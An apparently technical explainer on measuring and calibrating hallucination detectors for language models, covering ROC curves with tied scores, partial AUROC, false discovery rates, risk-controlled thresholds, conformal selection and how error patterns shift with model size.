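In an invented example, a builder has 1,000 labelled answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and groups them by how much the extra samples agree.

| Samples | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No majority | 16 | 40 | 71% |
| Partly agree | 64 | 40 | 38% |
| Fully agree | 720 | 120 | 14% |

The builder starts with a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing, then lowers it one group at a time.

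1. Flagging nothing gives the point (0, 0).
2. Flagging the answers with no majority gives a false alarm rate of 16/800 and a detection rate of 40/200, which is the point (0.02, 0.20).
3. Flagging the partly agreeing answers as well gives 80/800 and 80/200, or (0.10, 0.40).
4. Flagging everything gives (1, 1).

Straight lines join the points. In general, if A(c) is the false alarm rate at threshold c and D(c) is the detection rate, the height of the curve at a false alarm rate u is D(A⁻¹(u)). You find the threshold that produces u and read off its detection rate. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* gives this definition in slightly different notation. In the example, no threshold produces a false alarm rate between 0.10 and 1, because all 840 unanimous answers have the same score. A detector could reach the line between the points at 0.10 and 1 only by flagging some of the unanimous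 answers at random. Flagging half of them would add about 360 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which gives (0.55, 0.70), the midpoint of the line.

*Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, an article about models that predict where species live, describes the same pattern. A score with no ties produces a curve of vertical and horizontal steps, while tied scores produce diagonal segments.

### What the area means

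AUROC is the area under this curve. Each straight segment has a trapezoid below it, with an area equal to its width times its average height:

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.002 + 0.024 + 0.630 = 0.656

On the scale from 0 to 100 used so far, the AUROC is 65.6.

The same number is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores above a randomly chosen correct answer, counting a tie as half. The 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones form 160,000 pairs. The hallucination scores higher in 37.6% of them, the two tie in 56.0%, and the correct answer scores higher in 6.4%. Adding half the ties to the first figure gives 37.6% + 28.0% = 65.6%. Statisticians call this pair count the Mann–Whitney U statistic.

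With so many ties, a small programming mistake can change the AUROC greatly. Suppose a program sorts the answers by score, leaves tied answers in file order, and draws one step per answer. The AUROC is 93.6 if the file lists hallucinations first, because every tie then counts as a success, and 37.6 if it lists them last. A builder can check for this mistake by shuffling the file and recomputing the AUROC.

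Fitting a smooth curve can also mislead. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of people reading CT scans of the colon, found that different fitting methods gave very different areas for the same data, especially when the measured points covered only a small part of the graph. In the example here, the last measured point before the corner is (0.10, 0.40), so the remaining 90% of the graph's width has no measured points. A standard fit, which assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves, would pass through the two middle points and have an area of about 0.72. Almost all of the extra area lies in the range where the detector has no thresholds.

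### The steep start and the long straight segment

The slope of each segment is its group's share of all hallucinations divided by its share of all correct answers. For answers with no majority, the slope is 0.20/0.02, or 10, so every 1% of correct answers flagged comes with 10% of the hallucinations. The slope falls to 2.5 for partly agreeing answers and to 0.67 for unanimous ones. The curve starts steeply because a consistency score is good at finding inconsistent errors.

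The segment from (0.10, 0.40) to (1, 1) contains the other 120 hallucinations, 60% of the total. These are self-consistent errors, and they have the same score as 720 correct answers, so no threshold on this score can separate the two groups.

Ranking the inconsistent answers better would hardly raise the AUROC. Even if all 80 inconsistent errors scored above every correct answer, the long segment would stay where it is and the AUROC would rise only from 65.6 to 67.0. Drawing more samples would add points to the steep part, but would shorten the long segment only if some of the unanimous answers turned out to vary.

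A published curve is therefore more informative than its area. If a consistency score's curve ends in a long straight line to the top right corner, the height where the line begins is the share of errors the detector can catch before it has to flag every unanimous answer. A height of 0.40 means it can catch 40% of them.

### Curves that touch or cross the diagonal

A detector that flags answers at random catches 10% of hallucinations at a 10% false alarm rate and 50% at 50%, so its curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and its AUROC is 50. Most of the detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on RAGTruth had an AUROC close to 50.

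A curve can have an area of 50 without following the diagonal, because a dip below the diagonal can cancel out a bulge above it. Li and colleagues, who combined scores using p-values, may have found such a case on GSM8K mathematics questions with Llama-3.2-3B. Semantic entropy with token probabilities had an AUROC of 50.2, but at a 10% false alarm rate it caught only 0.8% of hallucinations, while random flagging would catch about 10%. Unless ties kept the actual false alarm rate well below 10%, the curve must start below the diagonal and cross it later.

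A curve can also lie mostly below the diagonal. For Qwen3-4B on CoQA, semantic entropy from group sizes had an AUROC of 33.6 and caught 1.5% of hallucinations at the same false alarm limit. Reversing the score would help in this case.

Reversing the score does not fix a dip that affects only the start of the curve. Suppose 10% of a model's correct answers are to questions with many right answers, such as "Name a river in France". The sampled answers to these questions vary widely, so the correct answers score higher than any hallucination. If the score ranks everything else perfectly, the curve runs along the bottom to (0.10, 0) and then jumps to the top. Its AUROC is 90, but a detector that must keep false alarms below 10% catches no hallucinations. The builder has to identify open-ended questions and handle them separately.

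### When two curves cross

If one curve is above another everywhere, its detector is better at every false alarm rate. The curves often cross, and then the detector with the larger area under its curve can be worse at the threshold a builder needs.

Suppose the builder tries another detector on the same 1,000 answers, a judge model that sorts them into three levels of suspicion. The most suspicious group has 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the middle group has 240 and 110, and the least suspicious group has 480 and 50. The points on its ROC curve are (0.10, 0.20), (0.40, 0.75) and (1, 1), and its AUROC is 67.8, about two points higher than that of the consistency score. But if the builder can accept at most 80 false alarms, the consistency score catches 80 hallucinations and the judge catches 40. The curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 27%, and the judge is better only above that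 rate.

### An AUROC of 85.6 and no detections

Li and colleagues report a much more extreme case. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, lexical similarity had an AUROC of 85.6, but its detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate was 0.0%. Semantic entropy with token probabilities caught 67.0% of hallucinations at the same false alarm rate, even though its AUROC was lower, at 82.1.

The paper does not explain the zero. Tied scores are the most likely cause, but this is an inference. Without ties, the most suspicious 10% of correct answers would all have to score above every hallucination, as in the example with the French rivers. The AUROC could then be at most 90, and to reach 85.6, the detection rate would have to jump from zero to an average of 95% over the rest of the range.

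Ties can produce the same figures much more easily. Suppose 12% of correct answers and 70% of hallucinations share the highest possible score. A threshold flags either all of these answers or none, so the false alarm rate jumps from 0 to 12%. The only threshold that keeps this rate within a 10% limit flags nothing. If the next point on the curve is (0.30, 0.92), the AUROC is 86.

The 2025 preprint of the paper supports this explanation. In it, Li and colleagues also found detection rates of zero for lexical similarity on two sets of mathematics questions, despite AUROCs of up to 85.5. They attributed this to reducing each answer to its final number and computing the score on unique outputs only. Their labelling rule also tolerates a couple of wrong samples, so more than 10% of the questions labelled correct may have contained at least one wrong number.

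Removing duplicates gives a single wrong sample far too much influence. If 19 of 20 sampled answers are 18 and the other is 20, 90% of the pairs agree. Without duplicates, only one pair remains, and its two numbers have no overlap, so the question gets the highest possible score, as if the model had been guessing. TriviaQA answers are also short, so the same thing could happen there, although neither version of the paper reports that it did.

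Other runs fit this account too. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, the detection rate averaged 30.1% over ten repeats with different random calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, while the AUROC varied by only 0.7. Seven repeats at 43% and three at zero would give almost the same average and spread. You would expect this pattern if a large tied group made up almost exactly 10% of the correct answers, falling just inside the limit in some repeats and just outside it in others.

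For Mistral-7B, the preprint reports an AUROC of 85.1 and a detection rate of 45.0%. The detection rate fell to zero in the later version, while the AUROC barely changed. This comparison is less reliable, because the AUROC of semantic entropy also fell, from 92.0 to 82.1, which suggests that the researchers changed other parts of the calculation. If ties are the cause, a plot of the curve would have shown a straight line from (0, 0) to a first point at a false-positive rate above 10%.

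### Measuring the part of the curve that matters

AUROC is also the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* notes. Most of those rates have no practical use. In the 1,000-answer example, 0.630 of the total area of 0.656 comes from false alarm rates above 10%. *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* makes the same point about medical screening, where the area depends mostly on false alarm rates far above those of any useful test. Three other measures avoid this problem or measure something else.

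#### Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

The height of the ROC curve at one point is the share of hallucinations the detector catches at a given false-positive rate. This measure suits a system with a firm limit on how many correct answers it can block. If that limit is 10% of correct answers, the consistency score catches 40% of hallucinations.

Anyone reporting such a figure should explain how they handled ties. No threshold on the consistency score meets a 5% limit exactly. A builder can use the nearest stricter threshold, which catches 20%, or also flag some of the partly agreeing answers at random, which catches 27.5% on average.

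Setting a very low limit on the false alarm rate requires a large test set. With 800 correct answers, a 1% rate means only eight are falsely flagged, so a few unusual answers can move the threshold a long way. In their preprint, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds for the individual scores using the labels of the correct test answers. The published detection rates are therefore the highest each score could have achieved at that limit, and a threshold from a separate calibration set may do worse.

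#### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under one part of the curve:

partial AUROC = ∫ ROC(u) du, from u = u₁ to u = u₂

The lower limit of the range is usually 0 and the upper limit is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, according to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*. For the consistency score, the area from 0 to 0.10 is 0.002 + 0.024 = 0.026. Dividing by the width of the range gives 0.26, so the detector catches 26% of hallucinations on average over that range. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* uses the same range and division, and also reports the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

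On this scale a random detector gets 0.05. Some software rescales the result again so that a random detector gets 0.50, and the consistency score would then get 0.61. Partial areas are comparable only if they use the same range and scaling.

Partial AUROC is most useful when a builder knows roughly which false alarm rates are acceptable but has not settled on one. It uses less of the data than the full area, so a real difference between two detectors is harder to establish, and the result can depend heavily on the chosen range. Comparing detectors over a range can also give a different result from comparing them at a single point. *A new concordant partial AUC* describes an analysis by McClish of one person's readings of CT scans, with and without the patients' clinical history. The two curves differed significantly at a false alarm rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

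#### Area under the rejection-accuracy curve

Some systems refuse to answer the questions that look most suspicious. For such systems, Xue and colleagues report the area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC), which they take from Farquhar and colleagues. The curve shows how accurate the answers are when the system keeps only the least suspicious X%, and the area is the average of this accuracy over all X.

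In the example, 80% of answers are right if the system refuses nothing. Refusing the 56 answers with no majority leaves 784 right out of 944, or 83.1%. Refusing the partly agreeing answers too leaves 720 right out of 840, or 85.7%. The remaining answers all have the same score, so further refusals do not improve accuracy on average. The AURAC is 85.3, compared with 80.0 for random refusals and 97.9 for a perfect detector.

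AURAC depends on the target model's accuracy as well as on the detector. If half of the model's answers were wrong and the ROC curve stayed the same, the AURAC would drop to about 59. AURAC is therefore good for comparing detectors on one model's answers to one set of questions, or for judging a model and a detector together, but not for comparing detectors tested on different models.

The next table applies all four measures to the consistency score and the judge.

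| Measure | Consistency score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Detection rate at 10% false alarms | 40% | 20% |
| Partial AUROC from 0 to 10%, divided by the width | 26% | 10% |
| AURAC | 85.3 | 87.6 |

The judge has the better AURAC because the answers it rates least suspicious are more often right (480 of 530, or 90.6%). It is the better choice for a system that answers only about half of its questions, while the consistency score is better for one that can tolerate few false alarms.

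### The missing base rate

Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose AUROC as their main measure partly because it does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations in the test set, so they can compare results across datasets where that proportion differs. For the same reason, neither AUROC nor the ROC curve can show how many of a detector's flags are false.

Each axis of the curve uses only one kind of answer. If the example had 8,000 correct answers instead of 800, with the same distribution of scores, every point on the curve would stay in the same place, but the detector would flag ten times as many correct answers. When one class is much rarer than the other, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* recommends plotting precision against the detection rate, which gives a curve that does change with the base rate.

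## Drawing the false-discovery-rate curve and setting a threshold

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged answers that are correct. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on the base rate of hallucinations.

### The formula

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let π be the base rate, F the false alarm rate and T the detection rate. There are (1 − π)N correct answers, of which the detector flags a share F, and πN hallucinations, of which it flags a share T. When you divide the flagged correct answers by all flagged answers, N cancels out:

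FDR = (1 − π)F / ((1 − π)F + πT)

The consistency score in the previous section has two useful thresholds, a stricter one at the ROC point (0.02, 0.20) and a looser one at (0.10, 0.40). At a base rate of 20%, the stricter threshold has an FDR of 0.016/(0.016 + 0.040), or 28.6%.

| Base rate | FDR at (0.02, 0.20) | FDR at (0.10, 0.40) | FDR if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65.5% | 82.6% | 95% |
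| 20% | 28.6% | 50.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 20.0% | 50% |

The ROC curve is the same in all three rows. Real base rates vary even more than the ones shown here. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a true-positive rate of 0.40 would have an FDR of 80% at the 6% error rate mentioned earlier for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA, and 2% at the 92% error rate for GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

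correct flags ÷ hallucinations flagged = ((1 − π)/π) × (F/T)

At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 correct answers for every hallucination. An FDR of 20% means one correct answer flagged for every four hallucinations flagged, so T has to be at least 19 × 4 = 76 times F. A detector that caught 40% of hallucinations could flag at most about 0.5% of correct answers. The consistency score's best ratio of T to F is 10, so it can't get near this target when the model is wrong this rarely.

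### One batch and the long run

The formula gives a long-run rate. The share of correct answers among the flags in one batch is called the false discovery proportion, and *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) defines the FDR as its expected value. The two can differ a lot when there are few flags. With 56 flags and a long-run rate of 28.6%, about 16 of the flagged answers will be correct on average, but the proportion in a single batch will typically fall between 17% and 40%. A builder may therefore measure 20% on one test set and 35% on the next even though the detector and the conditions haven't changed.

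When a batch has no flags, the proportion of flags that are wrong is usually set to zero, as in *Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024). Suppose a detector flags nothing in nine batches out of ten and flags one correct answer in the tenth. Its FDR under this definition is 10%, although every flag it raises is wrong. The formula above would give 100%, because it divides the expected number of wrong flags by the expected number of flags. For batches with many flags, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

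### Reading the curve

To draw the FDR curve, the builder sorts the labelled answers from most to least suspicious and lowers the threshold one score at a time. The horizontal axis is the share of all answers flagged, (1 − π)F + πT, and the vertical axis is the FDR among those flagged answers. At a base rate of 20%, the consistency score's curve passes through (5.6%, 28.6%), (16%, 50%) and (100%, 80%).

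Every FDR curve ends at 1 − π, the share of all answers that are correct, because at that point the detector has flagged every answer. If the score carries no information, the flagged answers contain the same mix of correct and hallucinated answers as the full set, so the curve is flat at 1 − π. A perfect detector's curve stays at zero until it has flagged all the hallucinations, then rises.

If the curve starts high, the most suspicious answers are often correct. The French rivers example is an extreme case, in which 10% of correct answers score above every hallucination. At a base rate of 20%, the FDR is 100% for the first 80 flags in 1,000 answers, so a reviewer with time for only 50 flags would find no hallucinations. The FDR then falls to 28.6% after 280 flags and rises to 80% once every answer is flagged.

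The curve is most useful to someone with a fixed amount of reviewing time. Suppose the base rate is 20% and a reviewer can read 100 of every 1,000 answers. Using the consistency score, the reviewer starts with the 56 answers that have no majority, then has to pick the other 44 at random from the 104 partly agreeing answers. On average, about 43 of the 100 flagged answers will be correct.

The left end of the curve can mislead because it is based on few flags. With five flags, a single answer moves the FDR by 20 percentage points. Joining points with straight lines, which is correct on an ROC curve, gives the wrong FDR here. If the detector also flagged a random half of the unanimous answers, it would flag 58% of all answers with an FDR of 76%, but a straight line from (16%, 50%) to (100%, 80%) would give 65%.

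### Precision-recall curves and their chance level

Precision is 1 − FDR, so a precision-recall curve contains the same information as an FDR curve. The area under it, AUC-PR, is often computed as average precision: each rise in the detection rate multiplied by the precision at that threshold, added up. For the consistency score at a base rate of 20%:

0.2 × 0.714 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has a chance level that depends on the base rate of hallucinations, π. A detector that flags answers at random has precision π at every detection rate, so the area under its precision-recall curve is also π. An AUC-PR of 0.36 is therefore well above chance when the base rate is 20%, but below chance when it is 50%.

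The same ROC curve gives an AUC-PR of 0.13 at a base rate of 5% and 0.64 at a base rate of 50%. Reports of AUC-PR should therefore include the base rate.

### Two quantities called FDR

Much of the work on thresholds comes from selective answering, where the thing to "discover" is a trustworthy answer. "FDR" there means the error rate among accepted answers:

error rate among accepted answers = π(1 − T) / (π(1 − T) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

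The table compares the two quantities for the looser threshold, with the ROC point (0.10, 0.40).

| Base rate | Correct answers among those flagged | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.6% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The rates in the middle and last columns move in opposite directions as the base rate changes. The middle column matters to someone reviewing flagged answers, and the last column to a user who reads only the accepted ones. At a base rate of 5%, the detector would be nearly useless to the reviewer, but it would reduce the share of wrong answers the user sees from 5% to 3.4%.

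A claim to control the FDR can refer to errors among the answers the system keeps or among those it holds back. The formula is the quickest way to tell which. Here, FDR always refers to flagged answers.

### From an observed rate to an upper bound

The simplest way to set a threshold, choosing the loosest one that meets the target on a calibration set, is too optimistic. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested it with a 15% target for errors among accepted answers, using two models, two datasets and 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The test error rate exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits.

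A safer method replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for selective answering, in three steps.

1. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted calibration answers, m, and the wrong ones among them, w.
2. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure the builder will tolerate, usually 5%.
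3. Take the loosest threshold for which the bound meets the target, both there and at every stricter threshold.

The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the largest true error rate at which you would still see as few errors as you observed, or fewer, with probability δ. Suppose a threshold accepts 300 calibration answers and 12 are wrong, an observed rate of 4%. If the true rate were 6.4%, you would expect about 19 errors, and 12 or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 6.4%, so this threshold meets a 7% target but not a 5% one. For w errors among m accepted answers, software can compute the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w.

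Wang and colleagues also tried a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a short formula:

upper bound = w/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

For 12 errors in 300, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 4% + 7.1%, or 11.1%. This bound is valid but much looser than the Clopper-Pearson bound, so it rules out some thresholds that Clopper-Pearson would allow.

Both bounds are loose when a threshold accepts few answers. If it accepts one calibration answer and that answer is right, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate is still 95%. Even with no errors, a builder needs 29 accepted answers to show that the error rate is below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. This is a problem in the third step, because the strictest threshold may accept a single answer and fail, and then no looser threshold can pass. The scan has to start at a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of answers,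 and the builder should choose it without looking at the calibration labels.

The same calculation works for flagged answers if you count the correct ones. If 16 of 56 flagged answers are correct, the observed FDR is 28.6% and the upper bound is about 40%.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A 95% bound fails for 5% of calibration sets. This is acceptable for one threshold chosen in advance, but a builder who tests many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to choose an unsafe one. If N unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 thresholds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) introduces the problem with this calculation. Real thresholds share most of their accepted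 answers, so their results are not independent and the true probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the upper bound for 12 errors in 300 rises from 6.4% to about 8.3%. The correction is simple, but the bound becomes even looser with hundreds of thresholds.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recommends fixed-sequence testing when the builder knows roughly which thresholds are safest. The builder lists the thresholds from safest to least safe before seeing the calibration labels, then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The builder can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.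 COIN's requirement that every stricter threshold also pass has the same effect, provided that the list and the starting point are fixed beforehand.

A third option is to divide the labelled answers into two parts. The builder tries as many thresholds as they like on one part, then tests only the chosen one on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives guarantees for both this method and Bonferroni, in a system that accepts solutions to mathematics problems with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Splitting avoids the correction but leaves fewer answers for the final bound. If the chosen threshold fails, the builder can't test another on the same answers without a correction.

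### Conformal selection

COIN sets a threshold once and applies it to every later answer. Conformal selection instead considers a batch of new answers together. Bai and Jin describe it as a way to pick cases of interest from unlabelled data while controlling the FDR. If the cases of interest are hallucinations, it works like this:

1. The builder labels n calibration answers, both right and wrong.
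2. For each new answer, the detector computes a p-value:

   p = (1 + number of correct calibration answers that look at least as suspicious) ÷ (1 + n)

3. It sorts the p-values of the m new answers and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most q × k/m, where q is the target FDR.
4. It flags the k answers with the smallest p-values.

The third step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which here compares one score across many answers. Li and colleagues used a related procedure to limit false alarms when comparing several scores for the same answer.

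Suppose the calibration set and the new batch each contain 1,000 answers with the mix from the running example, and the target FDR is 35%. Sixteen correct calibration answers have no majority, so a new answer with no majority has a p-value of 17/1,001, or 0.017. The new batch has 56 such answers, and the limit for k = 56 is 0.35 × 56/1,000, or 0.0196, so the detector can flag them all. The partly agreeing answers have a p-value of 0.081, which is above their limit of 0.056, so the detector flags none of them. With a target of 25%, the limit for answers with no majority would drop to 0.014, below their p-value, and the detector would flag nothing.

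In effect, the procedure uses the calibration set to estimate how many correct answers a threshold would flag, then compares that estimate with the total number of answers the threshold flags in the new batch. The guarantee covers the average FDR over many calibration sets and batches, so individual batches can exceed the target.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, use conformal selection to control the error rate among accepted answers. They train a small model to predict whether an answer is correct and use its output as the score. On TriviaQA, the average error rate stayed within the target at every level they tried, from 5% to 95%. They also tested a simpler rule that accepted an answer if the language model's stated confidence was at least 1 minus the target. This rule failed to control the error rate because the language model was overconfident.

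Unless the method adjusts for reusing data, the builder has to compare scores on labelled answers that are separate from the calibration set and the new batch. Bai and Jin tested a "greedy" approach that ran conformal selection with several scores and kept whichever selected the most cases. Its FDR far exceeded the target in their experiments on drug discovery and on radiology reports written by a model. Their own method allows this reuse by adjusting the p-values and the final selection.

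#### Comparing COIN with conformal alignment

Wang and colleagues report that COIN keeps many more correct answers than conformal alignment. At a 15% target, COIN accepted 85% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, while conformal alignment accepted 49%.

This comparison isn't quite fair to conformal alignment. Over 100 random splits, the researchers counted a method's result as zero whenever the test error rate exceeded the target. Conformal alignment controls only the average error rate, so it can exceed the target in many splits and still meet its guarantee. COIN aims to stay below the target in at least 95% of cases, so it loses far less under this rule.

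The effect can be strong. In another of their results, with Vicuna-13B and a 25% target, the Hoeffding version of COIN scored 92%, 13 points more than the Clopper-Pearson version. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than Clopper-Pearson's, so the Hoeffding version can't accept more answers from the same calibration set. It presumably scored higher because its stricter thresholds led to fewer zeros.

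### Cheaper guarantees and their limits

Upper bounds make a system reject many correct answers, and two papers from 2026 examine less strict rules. Both start from an earlier method called Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), which accepts a threshold if

errors + 1 ≤ target × accepted answers

With 12 errors in 300 and a 5% target, the condition is 13 ≤ 15, so the threshold passes, although its Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 6.4% is above the target. LEC searches all thresholds and takes the loosest one that passes, even if several stricter ones fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which this rule exceeds its target on average. A lucky run of correct answers in the calibration data can make a threshold look safe, and the search picks out such thresholds.

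Lin and Dong's alternative, A-CRC-QA, uses nearly the same test but also requires every stricter threshold to pass. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the calibration set grows without limit but does not cover a set of any particular size. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA with a 15% target.

| Rule | Error rate among accepted answers | Share of answers accepted | Splits above the target |
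|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate only | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 45.8% | 27% |
| A-CRC-QA | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |
| Hoeffding bound | 11.1% | 30.1% | 1% |

The rules that accept more answers also miss the target more often. LEC and A-CRC-QA stay below 15% on average, but a builder usually sets one threshold from one calibration set, so the last column matters more than the average.

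The gap between LEC and A-CRC-QA is uncertain. Without its condition on stricter thresholds, A-CRC-QA is almost the same rule as LEC. Yet when Lin and Dong removed that condition, A-CRC-QA exceeded the target in 65% of CoQA splits, averaged over both models, while LEC exceeded it in only 25.5%. The published A-CRC-QA formula also has COIN's starting problem. Unless several answers tie for the safest score, the first threshold accepts only one answer and fails, which rules out every later threshold.

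Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a different repair, SC-LEC. The builder first finds a safe threshold, the anchor, and measures its margin on separate data. The margin is the share of answers the anchor accepts multiplied by the gap between the target error rate and the error rate among those answers. If the anchor accepts half of all answers and 4% of those are wrong, a 10% target gives a margin of 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.03. The builder can then loosen the threshold to accept more answers, as long as the margin would cover the loss if every extra answer were wrong. With 1,000 calibration answers and this margin, the builder can accept at most 33 more. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but only on average over calibration sets, and the method adds little when the margin is small.

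### What breaks a guarantee

All these methods assume that new answers come from the same mix as the calibration answers. In the running example, when the base rate of errors is 20%, 14.3% of the unanimous answers are wrong. If harder questions raise the base rate to 50% and the ROC curve stays the same, 40% of the unanimous answers are wrong, which is far above the 15% limit that the same threshold was supposed to guarantee.

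In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested several such changes, mostly on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC Challenge. Their scores use token probabilities, but black-box scores rely on the same assumption. They aimed for at most 10% errors among accepted answers.

- **Harder questions.** They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. These figures partly reflect the use of the detector's own score to define difficulty. With another model's score, they were 31% and 36%.
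- **A new prompt.** A threshold set with the standard prompt gave 20.3% errors when Qwen3-4B received a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Recalibration reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.
- **A different dataset.** Thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, accepted nothing on ARC Challenge for two of the three models. With labelled ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least 50 before it could answer anything, and with 500 it answered 70%.

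A new version of the target model can break a guarantee in the same way, because it may make different mistakes and its answers may be more or less consistent. If a provider replaces the model behind an API, the user is left with calibration answers from the old model. Changing the numerical precision of a model's weights also shifts its scores, so Salem and colleagues recommend recalibrating after that too.

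The threshold also depends on the calibration labels. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of them at random, Qwen3-4B answered 57% of the questions instead of 85%, and its error rate fell. Random flips are fairly harmless here because most answers are correct, so most flips label a correct answer as an error. But a lenient judge that marks wrong answers as correct makes the bound too low, so the system accepts too many errors. By default, COIN labels an answer to an open-ended question as correct if its embedding is similar enough to the reference's, so an answer with the wrong date could be labeled correct.

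#### Separate guarantees for groups of questions

A guarantee across all questions can hold even when one group has a high error rate. Salem and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each group, such as easy, medium and hard questions, and apply the Bonferroni correction across groups. If a group has no workable threshold, or its threshold rejects a question, the system tries the threshold for a broader group. With this method, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the overall target in any of 500 trials on ARC Challenge. With a single threshold, they exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials, respectively.

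The single threshold's failures may come partly from how it was chosen. The researchers tried 100 candidates and took the loosest that passed a 95% bound, without correcting for the number tried. They attribute the failures to the small calibration set.

With the group method, the model also answered far fewer questions, 48% instead of 85% for Qwen3-4B. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold so that the model answered the same number of questions, the groups were protected about equally well in five of six comparisons, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. But a builder would not know in advance how strict to make the single threshold, and the group method determines this from the calibration data.

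### Poor scores and empty guarantees

The guarantees in *Learn then Test* hold whatever the quality of the model or the score, because the bound depends only on how many accepted calibration answers were wrong. A poor score reduces the number of answers the system can accept. When Salem and colleagues used a small classifier trained to predict correctness as the score, the system accepted 5% of Qwen3-4B's answers on ARC Challenge. With their default score, it accepted 85% under the same target.

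Smaller differences between scores also affect how many answers are accepted. In Lin and Dong's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 69.1 and accepted 39.1% of answers, while a score with an AUROC of 73.5 accepted 42.6% with the same targets and calibration method. When Lin and Dong set a target of at most 5% errors, they found no usable threshold in 16% of the CoQA splits and 22% of the splits of MedMCQA, a set of medical questions.

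Self-consistent errors can make a target impossible to meet, however many labels the builder collects. In the running example, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts only the 840 unanimous ones, and 120 of those (14.3%) are wrong. A larger calibration set would bring the upper bound closer to 14.3% but not below it, so a valid method with a target of 10% has to reject every answer.

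## Why a detector fails on some model sizes

The same consistency detector can work well on one model and poorly on another from the same family, because models of different sizes make different mixtures of errors and a consistency score can find only some of them. Larger models are wrong less often, but a larger share of their errors are self-consistent, meaning that the model repeats them from sample to sample. Because larger models make fewer errors, a larger share of the answers the detector flags are correct. With small models, the detector may flag correct answers because those answers can vary from sample to sample.

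### How the mix of errors changes with size

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

For each question, the researchers took the model's answer at temperature 0 and had a language model grade it against the reference. If the answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent only if all 16 answers entailed one another, and inconsistent otherwise. The table gives their counts for TriviaQA and the shares calculated from those counts.

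| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
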